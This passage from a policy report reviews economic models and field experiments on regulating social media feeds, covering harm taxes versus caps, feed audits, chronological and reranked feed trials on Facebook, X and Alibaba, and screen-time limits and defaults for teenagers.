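Rules that help rival platforms are less reliable. One such rule is the EU requirement that some large services let their users communicate with users of competing services. If most users ignore harm, these rules do not improve welfare, because the established platform keeps showing as much harmful content as it can. If many users are informed, a stronger rival can push the established platform to show less harmful content, but past a certain point users split between the two and everyone is worse off. The best outcome, with no harmful content on either platform, requires a large share of informed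 users and two evenly matched platforms.

### Tax or cap when the regulator is unsure of costs

In the worked example, the harm tax and the cap lead to the same feed because the regulator knows exactly what the platform earns from each minute. In practice, the regulator would have to guess. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) shows which tool does better in that situation, for pollution and other problems where a government can set either a price or an amount.

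Suppose the regulator expects a minute of viewing to earn 2 cents, so it sets the tax at 2 cents per harmful minute, or the cap at 2/3. In fact, a minute earns either 1 cent or 3 cents.

| A minute of viewing earns | Weight under the tax | Harmful minutes under the tax | Weight under the cap | Harmful minutes under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 0.67 | 4.4 |
| $0.03 | 0.75 | 5.6 | 0.67 | 4.4 |

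Under the tax, the platform removes more harm when removal is cheap and less when it is expensive. If every harmful minute does the same 2 cents of damage, the regulator would have chosen the same amounts had it known the true cost of removal, so the tax beats the cap in both cases.

The regulator should choose the cap if the damage jumps to 50 cents for each harmful minute beyond 4.5 a day. If viewing earns 3 cents, the taxed platform goes 1.1 minutes past that point, and the result is about 53 cents per user per day worse than under the cap. If viewing earns 1 cent, the tax is still better, but only by about 1 cent.

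Weitzman's general result compares two slopes. Let c be how quickly the cost of removing one more unit of harm rises, and b how quickly the benefit of removing one more unit falls. If σ² measures the uncertainty about costs, the advantage of the tax is approximately

σ² × (c − b) / 2c²

The tax is better than the cap when c is larger than b, and worse when c is smaller. Uncertainty about the harm does not by itself favour either tool. It favours the cap if the posts that earn the most also do the most damage, because a taxed platform would then remove the least harm when removing it mattered most. Such a link between earnings and damage seems plausible for engagement-based ranking.

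Applying the formula to feeds suggests different tools for different harms. An extra half hour of regretted scrolling probably does about as much damage as the previous half hour, which favours a tax. Posts that encourage self-harm probably become much more dangerous to a vulnerable teenager as they accumulate, which favours a limit. Nobody has measured how these harms grow with exposure well enough to be sure.

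### Checking a rule without seeing the code

A regulator can enforce some rules without knowing the weights. Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, propose an audit that needs only the feeds a platform produces and applies to rules requiring an algorithm to treat two kinds of user similarly. Their examples are a ban on targeting ads by sexual orientation and a rule that the selection of articles giving medical advice on COVID-19 should not depend on the reader's politics.

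The auditor makes up pairs of user profiles that differ only in the relevant respect, such as politics. The platform runs its algorithm on both profiles, and the auditor describes the posts in each feed with numbers and tests whether the feeds differ by more than chance would explain. The auditor sets the false-alarm rate. The test needs no real user's data and still works after the platform changes its code.

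As a simplified example, suppose each of two feeds contains 50 posts, the auditor scores every post for political slant, and the scores follow a bell curve. With a 5% risk of a false alarm, the platform fails if the feeds' average slants differ by more than 0.39 times the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary within each feed. The platform would therefore fail with a difference of 0.3 if the standard deviation were 0.5, but would pass if the posts were more varied and it were 1.

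The platform therefore has a reason to add variety, which Cen and Shah count as a benefit of the audit. They also prove that compliance can cost the platform nothing under certain conditions, for instance if its earnings depend on a feed's average slant but not on its variety, and it has enough different posts to choose from.

But the platform in the example only made the difference between left-leaning and right-leaning users harder to detect, without reducing it. That is a good result if the aim is for people to see several points of view, but a poor one if the aim is equal treatment. The test also compares users only with each other, so a platform that set a = 1 for everybody would pass while showing everyone 10 harmful minutes a day.

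A later proposal, *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (2023), deals with part of this problem. Its audit checks that the platform's feed stays close to a baseline feed that reflects the user's own choices. A feed full of posts the user never asked for could fail this audit even if every user received the same feed. However, neither audit measures harm, so a tax office could not use either one to calculate how much a platform owes.

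### A harm tax needs a harm meter

The harm tax did well in the worked example because the government could count harmful minutes. In *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time*, Belgroun, Michel and Gandon (2025) propose a Pigouvian tax on capturing attention and discuss how hard the counting would be. In theory, the rate should equal the difference between what one more unit of attention costs society and what it costs the platform. To set it, a government would have to put a price on damage to mental health and on people's time, then subtract benefits such as access to information.

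Many countries tax carbon although nobody can price climate damage exactly, but this is only partly reassuring for a tax on feeds. Governments disagree about the price of a tonne of carbon dioxide, but they can measure how many tonnes are emitted. For feeds, both the price and the quantity are in doubt.

One answer is to tax something easier to count. Belgroun and colleagues discuss a proposal by Carnovale and Ramirez under which a platform would pay a charge for each user who spends more than a set time on it, and the charge would grow the longer the user stays. They suggest adding a similar charge for notifications above a daily limit.

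The worked example shows how a time tax could go wrong. Suppose the platform pays tax on every minute above 50 a day. At 1 cent a minute, it keeps the weight at a = 1 and pays the tax, because each extra minute still earns 2 cents. At 3 cents, it cuts the weight to about 0.29, which holds viewing at exactly 50 minutes. Compared with the harm tax, that removes 3.6 more harmful minutes but also 4.2 harmless ones. Real platforms have many kinds of users, so the reaction would be more gradual, but the rate still has to exceed what a minute earns to have much effect. Carnovale and Ramirez would base the rate on that revenue.

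Time is also a poor measure of harm, as Belgroun and colleagues acknowledge. A tax on time would treat an hour of a good course on YouTube the same as an hour of short clips, so it would give a platform no reason to replace the clips with the course.

The alternative is to classify the posts themselves. Platforms would soon learn which kinds of harmful post the classifier missed and could promote those instead. If the classifier missed half of all harmful minutes at random, the government could make up for it by doubling the rate, but when platforms can exploit the gaps, a higher rate makes doing so more profitable. The government would also have to decide which posts count as harmful. In the United States, according to *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, proposals to regulate harmful content directly already run into free speech protections and Section 230,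 the law that shields platforms from liability for what users post.

Measurement is difficult even when researchers can count everything they need. Garcia Pires, Mardan and Tremblay (2025), in *Recommender Systems and Competitive Harm*, describe two studies of whether Amazon favours its own products. One examined more than 8 million search results and found that Amazon ranked its own products an average of 24 places higher than similar products from other sellers. The other measured product visibility across the whole site, including in carousels and notifications, and found little sign of favouritism. A tax on self-preferencing would be large under the first measure and close to zero under the second.

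In a model of shopping sites by Garcia Pires and colleagues, recommending similar products lowers prices in mass markets but raises them in niche ones. A single tax on such recommendations would discourage those that lower prices along with those that raise them.

Ad revenue is much easier to measure, which is one reason both Acemoglu and colleagues and Romer chose to tax it. Companies already report revenue, and Romer notes that it is harder than profit to shift to a low-tax country. But such a tax can improve the feed only if it is high enough to make the platform change how it earns money.

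## Experiments that change the ranking

Field experiments measure how users react to a different feed, whereas economic models rely on assumptions about it. Researchers randomly assign a platform's real users to either the usual feed or an altered one and compare the two groups after a few days or months. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the feed.

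Each altered ranking resembles something a mandate could require. A date-ordered feed shows how users would react to a ban on profiling. Moving hostile posts down a feed corresponds to a rule about the ranking formula, and recommending products in a shop without using personal data corresponds to a strict data law.

Many of these trials measure affective polarization, the difference between how people feel about their own party and how they feel about the other. Participants rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) on a "feeling thermometer". Someone who rates their own party at 75 and the other at 25 has a gap of 50 points. In the United States, the average gap has widened by about 0.6 points a year over the past four decades, according to Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*.

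### Date order on Facebook and Instagram

Meta worked with outside academics on a series of experiments around the 2020 US election. In one, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), some participants saw the newest posts first while the others kept the normal ranking. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part (Princeton SPIA, 2023). The trial ran for three months, until 23 December 2020.

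*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the share of posts from untrustworthy sources in the Facebook feed rose by more than two thirds, while uncivil posts fell by almost half. Posts from sources that shared the user's politics dropped from 53.7% to 48.1% of the feed, and posts from the other side dropped from 20.7% to 18.7%. On Instagram, the changes in untrustworthy and uncivil posts were not statistically significant.

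People with date-ordered feeds spent substantially less time on both platforms and liked, shared and commented less. Some moved to rivals, and over the study period the group spent 2.2 more hours on TikTok (up 36%) and 5.6 more hours on YouTube (up 20%). Iyer puts the fall in time on Meta's platforms at 73%, which is probably a misreading, because in the same primer 73% is also how much more time the control group of a companion trial spent on Facebook than the average American user.

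Showing posts in date order had no statistically significant effect on affective polarization, issue polarization, knowledge of the election or whether people voted.

Two companion trials changed the Facebook feed in other ways, with the same result. One removed all reshared posts, which cut time on Facebook by about 5%, from 73% above the US average to 64% above it. The other, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan and colleagues, 2023), showed 23,377 users about a third fewer posts from sources that shared their politics. These users saw less uncivil language, but they scored the same as the control group on eight measures of attitudes, including affective polarization and belief in false claims. One likely reason is that politics and news make up only a small part of what people see on Facebook, so even a large change in ranking affects few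 political posts.

A chronological feed is therefore not necessarily less harmful, because sorting by date also removes the platform's demotion of low-quality posts. Whether the feed improves for users depends on how much the platform was demoting before the change, which later became the main dispute over the trial.

### The emergency changes to the comparison feed

While the trial was running, Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that these changes altered the control group's feed partway through, and that Guess and colleagues had not reported them. Using separate Meta data on news links, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the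 election and stayed lower until March 2021.

Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the date-ordered one, which means the date-ordered feed had 69% more. The changes were in place for 51 of the trial's 91 days. If they lowered the control group's figure by 24% on those days, the date-ordered feed would have had about 46% more untrustworthy content than Facebook's ordinary algorithm. If they lowered it by 24% throughout the trial, the difference would be 29%. Date order does worse in both cases, but by much less than 69%.

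This correction is rough because the two studies define untrustworthy content differently, and because false stories probably surged after the vote, which could have hidden part of the effect of the changes.

Guess and colleagues replied that their results compare date order with the algorithm Facebook used at the time, and that their overall conclusions stand. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, they also noted that they had warned in the original paper that a different ranking might give different results. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told *Science* that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely. Meta said it had been open about them. The company funded the research and supplied 12 of the co-authors, but had no right to approve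 the paper before publication.

*Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* argues that when academics use a platform's own classifiers and categories, other researchers cannot repeat the work, and reviewers cannot judge it properly if the paper doesn't disclose that it relied on them.

The criticism weakens the findings on both attitudes and exposure. The trial compared a chronological feed with an algorithm that Meta had temporarily toned down, so it can't rule out that a chronological feed would have reduced polarization relative to Meta's usual algorithm.

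### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran a trial without X's cooperation. In 2023, X let its users choose between an algorithmic tab and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one of the two tabs and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer.

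At the start, 76% of participants were using the algorithmic feed and 24% the date-ordered one, so some had to switch the algorithm on and others had to switch it off. The table gives the percentage-point difference between people who switched and people who kept their original feed.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on (1,206 users) | Switching it off (3,759 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
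| Gives priority to issues Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Only the differences for switching on are statistically significant. The sample for switching off was three times larger, so sample size does not explain its lack of significant effects. Neither switch changed affective polarization, party loyalty or wellbeing.

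A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants saw in each feed. News outlets produced 27% of posts in the date-ordered feed and 11% in the algorithmic one. The algorithmic feed had more posts from political activists (27% versus 22%), more conservative posts (17.1% versus 14.6%) and more liberal posts (33.0% versus 32.0%).

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the unequal effects to the accounts users followed after seeing these posts. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow conservative activists. Switching it off does not undo those follows, so a date-ordered feed still shows the activists' posts. After the trial, these users would have seen 60% more posts by conservative accounts in a date-ordered feed than people who had never left date order.

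This could also explain why date order changed no attitudes on Facebook, since the participants there had already received algorithmic recommendations for years. But the participants who started on X's date-ordered feed had chosen it, and they may differ from other users in ways the survey did not measure. Reweighting the sample by age, education and other traits did not remove the asymmetry. The political direction of the effect is specific to one platform in one summer, and the changes in opinion seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents.

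The finding suggests that the effect of a mandate for date-ordered feeds depends on when it reaches users. Existing users' lists of followed accounts already reflect the algorithm, whereas a law that starts new accounts on date order would act before that happens. This is an extrapolation, because the trial included only people already active on X.

### Moving hostile posts down

A regulator could also leave engagement-based ranking in place and change how it treats certain posts. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2024) tested this on X in the summer of 2024. A browser extension changed the feeds of 1,256 American users as they scrolled (The Decoder, *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*).

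The extension detected posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. In one trial it moved these posts down the feed. In a parallel trial it moved up posts of this kind that agreed with the user's politics. Each participant saw the normal feed for three days and the altered one for seven, then rated the opposing party again.

People who saw fewer hostile posts felt warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt colder. Seeing fewer raised warmth by 2.1 points on the feeling thermometer, roughly the size of the national change over three years. The opposite effects are good evidence that the posts caused the change, but a week-long trial can't show whether it lasts.

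Stray and colleagues ran a much longer test, from September 2024 to February 2025. Their extension altered the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. Each person in the treatment groups got one of five rankings, three of which came from a competition among researchers.

| Ranking | What it did | Change in polarization index (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
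| Uprank bridging, downrank toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions | Not significant |
| Diverse approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' voters to value | Not significant |
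| Add news | Inserted stories from 95 credible sources of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |

Across all five rankings, the index fell by 0.027 standard deviations and the thermometer gap by about 1.5 points, equivalent to two and a half years of the national trend. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Wellbeing, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side and support for political violence did not change. Users reported slightly worse experiences, mainly because of the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. Those two rankings inserted posts from accounts the user did not follow, possibly in place of posts the user valued.

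The polarization result is less secure than it looks on its own, because Stray and colleagues named ten main outcomes in advance and found significant effects on three. Even if a ranking had no effect, testing ten independent outcomes at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. However, all five rankings moved polarization in the same direction, and the size of the effect is close to what Piccardi and colleagues found, so a small real effect is more likely than a false positive.

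The effect on time is more surprising. Participants spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. X's own ranking was evidently not maximizing these users' time on the platform. A platform in that position could adopt a less hostile feed without losing viewing time. But in the toxicity experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, Twitter use fell after the extension hid toxic posts, so the result may depend on whether the new ranking replaces hostile posts or only removes them.

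These rankings would be hard to turn into a mandate. As with a harm tax, officials would have to decide which posts count as harmful, or approve the software used to classify them. The news ranking doesn't require judging individual users' posts, but someone has to pick the 95 sources.

### Ranking by what people say they want

A less intrusive rule might require platforms to ask users what they want to see, since people often click on things they wouldn't choose if asked.

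*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) collected users' reactions to individual tweets, some from the engagement-ranked timeline and some from a date-ordered one. After reading tweets picked by the algorithm, users tended to feel better about their own political group and worse about the other. The algorithm also selected more divisive tweets than users would have seen in a date-ordered feed of the accounts they followed. The study measured reactions to single tweets, and Milli and colleagues say it is unclear whether these add up to a lasting change in attitudes, given the results on Facebook.

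*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) examines how feeds might be ranked by what people say they want. Young American adults arranged news feeds for imaginary people and, in doing so, had to explain which values a feed should reflect and how they would trade them off. The study concludes that ranking by stated preferences could improve feed quality and user satisfaction if it complements engagement rather than replacing it. It did not test such a ranking in a live feed. People give up nothing when they arrange a feed for an imaginary person, but a real user who has asked for serious news may still scroll past it.

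### What it costs to remove personal data

The date-order trials measure how much user time and engagement platforms lose. On X, engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations among people who switched the algorithm on. Among those who switched it off, it fell by only 0.06, which could be chance. The loss was larger on Facebook and Instagram, and Cunningham and colleagues' account of platforms' own tests suggests that it does not fade within months. Time is only a proxy for revenue, and the clearest evidence on sales comes from shopping.

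*The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* describes a trial that Tianshu Sun and co-authors ran with Alibaba, China's largest e-commerce platform, on 555,800 customers. For the treated customers, the home page recommended products without using personal data such as demographics, past clicks or purchases. The click-through rate on recommended products fell by 75.3%, page views by 33.6% and the value of sales by 81.1%, according to CKGSB (2024), the Chinese business school where Sun works.

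Transactions fell by 86%, mostly because customers clicked less. If page views count the recommendations that customers looked at, the two falls in browsing multiply to about 84% fewer clicks. Few customers found anything to click on, but those who did were almost as likely to buy it as before.

Without personal data, the software defaulted to best sellers. The number of distinct products on the home page dropped from 4 million to about 280,000, and the top 1,000 filled 90% of the slots. Small and medium-sized sellers lost 90% of their sales value, and leading sellers lost 79%. USC Marshall's *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023) describes large merchants as not significantly affected, which is hard to reconcile with the 79% loss. Newer users, women and people in smaller cities cut their browsing and buying the most.

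These figures probably overstate what a data law would cost. The trial changed the home page, and customers who see nothing interesting there can still search for a product. If the sales figure covers only purchases that began with a recommendation, the loss for the whole site is smaller. Alibaba also had no reason to build the best possible recommender without personal data for a temporary test, but it would have one under a permanent law.

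Estimates for Netflix are much lower. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) fitted a model to viewing records and checked it against an experiment that varied the recommendations. They estimate that engagement would fall by 12% if Netflix recommended popular titles without personalization, and by 4% if it used matrix factorization, an older method that infers a person's tastes from people with similar histories.

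The method that reduces viewing by 4% still profiles users, so a rule that permitted only simpler profiling would reduce Netflix viewing by about 4%, while a ban on profiling would reduce it by about 12%. Netflix also has a far smaller catalogue than Alibaba, so a list of popular titles is a better guess at what any one person will like. A video app with millions of new clips a day may be closer to Alibaba in this respect.

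Netflix's loss would fall most heavily on titles of middling popularity, because viewers find hits anyway and even good targeting helps very niche titles little. The Alibaba trial showed a similar pattern among sellers. In both cases, ranking by overall popularity takes attention from all but the most popular titles or sellers.

Ordering posts by date has a different effect. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a chronological feed on X that shows users only accounts they have already reposted. Engagement falls on average but spreads more evenly across those accounts, because the algorithm no longer favours those that similar users like. A law that requires only a feed without profiling, as the DSA does for an optional feed on large platforms, lets the platform choose between these two very different results.

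### When a law changes everyone's feed

A trial changes only its participants' feeds, while a law would affect users, creators, advertisers and everybody else at once, so the law's effects could be larger or smaller than the trial's, or go in a different direction.

Other users' feeds matter because people see what their friends post and share. Participants with date-ordered feeds on Facebook still saw posts from friends whose feeds the algorithm ranked. If date order reduces hostility only when a whole circle of friends has it, the trial would have missed the effect.

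Creators matter even more, since many of them tailor their posts to the algorithm. A politician who gains attention by attacking opponents has no reason to stop because a few thousand people are in an experiment. Even a very large trial has this problem. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment on 8 million users of an Indian platform similar to TikTok, in which some users received random posts instead of personalized ones. The control group had 6 million people, so about 2 million received random posts. That is 1% of the platform's 200 million users, so creators would hardly notice the difference.

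Stray and colleagues expect creators to increase the effect of a platform-wide change, because ranking constructive posts higher would reward writing them. That is plausible for rules about hostility, although some creators would learn to word attacks so that the software misses them. Ranking by date would reward posting more often, which could fill feeds with repetitive material and make them worse than the trials suggest.

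The trials probably overstate what platforms would lose, because participants who found Facebook duller could spend the evening on TikTok, whose feed had not changed. If a law covered every large platform, some of that time would stay where it was. When a single platform loses 5% of its users' time, it has about 5% fewer ads to sell, but its rivals have as many as before. If every platform lost 5%, ads would be scarcer and their price might rise, in which case each platform would lose less than 5% of its revenue. The same reasoning applies to shops, because if the law covered all of them, customers could not take their spending to a competitor with better recommendations.

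The trial participants also differ from the users a law would cover. Researchers paid people in the X trial to stay on their assigned feed, yet only 85% reported doing so most of the time. A law that let users switch back, without paying them to stay, would keep fewer of them on the new feed. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, 17,095 people installed the extension, but the analysis covers only the 9,386 who kept it for a week and answered at least one survey. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones, so its effects would be smaller than those of a change to the platform itself.

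Meta's emergency measures came closest to a test on everyone, because they applied to all American Facebook users at once. The 24% fall in the share of views going to untrustworthy news therefore includes the effects of any response by publishers and other users. But there was no comparison group, and the fall began on election day, when the supply of news was also changing. Meta had reversed the measures by March 2021. Bagchi and colleagues cite internal documents and interviews in which some employees said the company did so to protect its growth.

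## Experiments with nudges and information

Nudges and information, unlike a change in the ranking, mostly work only if users behave differently. Their average effect is roughly the share of people who take up a tool multiplied by how much it changes those people's behaviour, so a tool can fail if either is small.

### A payment and a time limit in one trial

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested two kinds of tools on the same pool of people. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads in 2020 and asked them to install an Android app that recorded their screen time. The trial covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, on which participants initially spent an average of 153 minutes a day.

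Some participants, chosen at random, received a financial incentive of $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use of these apps over three weeks. A separate random draw decided who could set their own daily limit on each app. When the time ran out, the app closed, and in most cases the user could not reopen it straight away. The limits were optional, which makes the tool a nudge, though a stricter one than a reminder.

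The payment had the larger immediate effect, cutting use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, while it lasted. People who had received the offer still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the money stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Allcott and colleagues take this as a sign of habit formation, meaning that using an app less now makes people want it less later. The limit cut use by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks, and was still cutting it by 19 minutes a day in the final week.

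Over the 12 weeks, the payment saved about 32 hours per person and the limit saved about 31. The payment's total includes a small cut that people made after hearing about the offer but before it began.

The payment cost about $47 per person at the average reduction. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same trial, cites an estimate of 254 million social media users in the United States, so paying all of them for three weeks would cost about $12 billion. The limit, by contrast, costs little beyond the software, and participants were willing to give up $4.20 on average to keep it for another three weeks.

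The limit looks less effective at reducing total screen time. About 12 of the 22 minutes moved to other apps on the same phone, and participants reported using the limited services about 4 more minutes a day on other devices, which leaves a net cut of around 6 minutes. The payment caused no detectable shift to other apps. People with limits moved to apps they had been less likely to restrict, so they may have been happier with how they spent the time.

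Many people also extended their limits. If they had never done so, the limits they set would have cut use by about 53 minutes a day instead of 22. The researchers had helped participants set a limit that matched the screen time they said they wanted. With this help, 89% set a limit low enough to restrict them, and 78% still had one in the last three weeks. Allcott and colleagues expect that offering the feature without this help would have had less effect. The participants were volunteers with an average age of 34, so the trial can't show how children would respond.

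Using the apps less improved people's wellbeing only slightly. A wellbeing index rose by 0.09 standard deviations in the payment group, mostly because people could concentrate better, and by a statistically insignificant 0.04 in the limit group. Neither the payment nor the limit significantly changed happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

The trial also provides a rough estimate of what an unwanted hour costs a person, which the European Commission needed for its estimate of lost time. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 48 minutes of use a day and cost each person $4.62 over three weeks, or about 28 cents per unwanted hour. The figure is low because people still get some enjoyment from time they would rather have spent differently. If a law gives 100 million people an off switch, 1.8% use it and each of them avoids ten unwanted hours a year,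 they save 18 million hours. That is worth €180 million at €10 an hour and €4.5 million at €0.25.

### A sleep reminder that raised late-night use

A reminder in a ranked feed can change what else the feed shows. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, with more than 400 million daily users, in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a bonus to these clips' ranking scores for a random 10% of users. The bonus ended once a user had received one clip, so it directly changed at most one of the 400 or so videos in a person's daily feed.

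Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 from the control group. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the bonus group. Total use was 2.18% higher, or a little over two minutes a day for the average user, who spends about 1.8 hours a day on the app. Only 18.5% of users in the bonus group received a clip, compared with 2.3% in the control group. Among people who saw one because of the bonus, late-night use rose by an estimated 93%.

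Total use stayed 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six weeks after the campaign, and then the difference disappeared. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

According to Luo and colleagues, if the ranking model underestimated a user's interest in celebrity videos before the campaign, it rarely showed any. The user then had few chances to watch one, so the model got little evidence that its estimate was wrong.

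A simplified example with invented numbers shows how one clip can break this loop. Suppose the model estimates the chance that a user will watch a celebrity clip as

(clips watched + 1) ÷ (clips shown + 10)

and a clip needs at least a 15% chance to appear in the feed. A new user starts at 10%, so no celebrity clips appear, even if the user would happily watch four out of ten. Then the bonus puts one sleep reminder into the feed. If the user watches it, the estimate rises to 2 ÷ 11, or 18%, and celebrity clips now qualify without a bonus. If the user skips it, the estimate falls to 9% and nothing changes. The feed therefore becomes more appealing for people who liked the clip and stays the same for everyone else, so average use goes up.

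On the real platform, the model represents each user's tastes as a long list of numbers, so a user's response to one kind of video also changes the model's predictions for other kinds. After the campaign, games, anime, sports and astrology took up a larger share of the feed, and books, cars and news a smaller one. The categories that gained most tended to be ones celebrity fans were already seeing before the campaign.

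The rise in use is convincing because users were randomly assigned, but Luo and colleagues had to infer its cause from what appeared in the feeds. The mix of videos changed only slightly, probably too little to explain the whole rise. Games grew from about 3.9% of recommendations to 4.1%, which is less than one extra video a day, and celebrity videos gained even less. In almost every category, users also became more likely to watch the videos they were recommended, which Luo and colleagues attribute to better choices of videos within each category.

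A friendly message from a star might also have made people like the app more. Time spent on live streams, which the short-video ranking does not control, did not change. This is evidence against that explanation, but Luo and colleagues concede that they can't fully rule it out. They expected the largest effects among users who had been seeing a moderate number of celebrity videos. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

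About 70% of the extra viewing came after the campaign ended, so a one-week trial would have missed most of the effect and recorded a brief rise instead of a lasting change in the feed. The measured difference may also be too small, because control users share parts of the ranking model with treated users. If the model learned from the treated group, the control group's feeds may have become more engaging too. A team that only counted how many people watched the reminders would have judged the campaign a success.

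The result applies most directly to reminders that are entertaining videos. A plain message outside the ranked feed produces much less data for the model to learn from. A regulator that required reminders could therefore also require platforms to show them outside the ranked feed and to exclude users' responses to them from the training data.

### Opt-in tools and defaults on TikTok and Instagram

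In March 2023, TikTok announced a 60-minute daily limit for everyone under 18. The limit works as a prompt, since teenagers can dismiss it. Those who reach it can enter a passcode and carry on, which the company described as making "an active decision", GBH (2023) reported.

According to a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky, TikTok's own test found that its 60-minute time-limit prompt cut teenagers' average use from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) reported the figures from blacked-out passages that became public by accident. If every teenager had stopped at 60 minutes, the average would have fallen by at least 48.5 minutes. The actual drop of 1.5 minutes was at most about 3% of that. TikTok replied that the complaint cherry-picked quotes and took outdated documents out of context.

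Instagram's Take a Break, launched in December 2021, suggested a pause after a set time, but only to users who had switched it on. SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool*, a report from a 2026 trial in California, cited internal documents that put adoption among teenagers at 1.8% for Take a Break and 8.7% for Quiet Mode, which silences notifications at night. George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist, testified that fewer than 0.165% of teenage users switched on Take a Break and then took the break, according to The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default*.

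When the feature launched, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, wrote publicly that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. That figure is compatible with low adoption, since out of 1,000 teenagers, 18 would have switched the reminder on and about 16 would have kept it. According to Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026), Mosseri confirmed in court that Meta had never disclosed the adoption rate.

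In late 2024, Instagram turned Take a Break on by default for teenagers, as part of a package of restrictions called Teen Accounts. Meta says that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 have kept these restrictions. The jump from 1.8% to 97% exaggerates the default's effect, because users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings. Sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds would be a better test, but the figure does not include them.

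Users can also keep a default without doing what it suggests. Fortune (2026) noted that teenagers can swipe the break reminder away. TikTok reported a similar figure from its test of a guided meditation that interrupts teenagers' feeds after 10 p.m., with 98% of users under 16 leaving the feature on after trying it (Çıtak, 2025). That figure does not show how many of them put the phone down.

| Tool | How users get it | Take-up | Change in daily use |
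|---|---|---|---|
| Self-set limit in the 2020 trial (adults) | Optional, with guided set-up | 89% set a restrictive limit | −22 minutes (−16%) |
| TikTok's 60-minute prompt (under 18) | On by default, passcode to continue | Default for all | −1.5 minutes (−1.4%) |
| Instagram's Take a Break (teenagers, before the 2024 default) | Opt-in | 1.8% | Not reported |
| Instagram's Teen Accounts (ages 13 to 15) | On by default, parent's permission to loosen | 97% stay in | Not reported |
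| Celebrity sleep reminder | Extra ranking score | 18.5% received a clip | +2.2% |

Take-up and strength trade off against each other. Dividing the 22 minutes by the 89% who set a restrictive limit gives a saving of about 25 minutes for each of them. If Take a Break had worked that well for the 1.8% who adopted it, the average teenager would have saved less than half a minute a day. TikTok's prompt covered every teenager but was so easy to dismiss that it had little more effect.

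A default that takes some effort to override might do better than either. Allcott and colleagues suggest that policymakers could require default limits that users can adjust or turn off. Their 2020 trial also varied what happened when an app closed at its limit. Some people could extend the limit immediately, others had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and others could not extend it at all. A short wait gives the temptation time to fade but still lets people who need the app return to it. The limits built into iPhones and Android phones mostly allow an immediate override, and Allcott and colleagues say the right delay is still an open question.

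A strict default would also affect people who don't need it. In the trial, 42% of participants said they used their phones the right amount. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants but more than an hour for 32%. A default that is easy to turn off for good would burden satisfied users little, but others could turn it off in a weak moment. Under Meta's proposed settlement with US states in August 2026, only a parent could lift the default two-hour limit for under-18s, according to the California Attorney General's Office. Because teenagers could not lift the limit themselves, it would not be a nudge for them.

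### Accuracy prompts and warning labels

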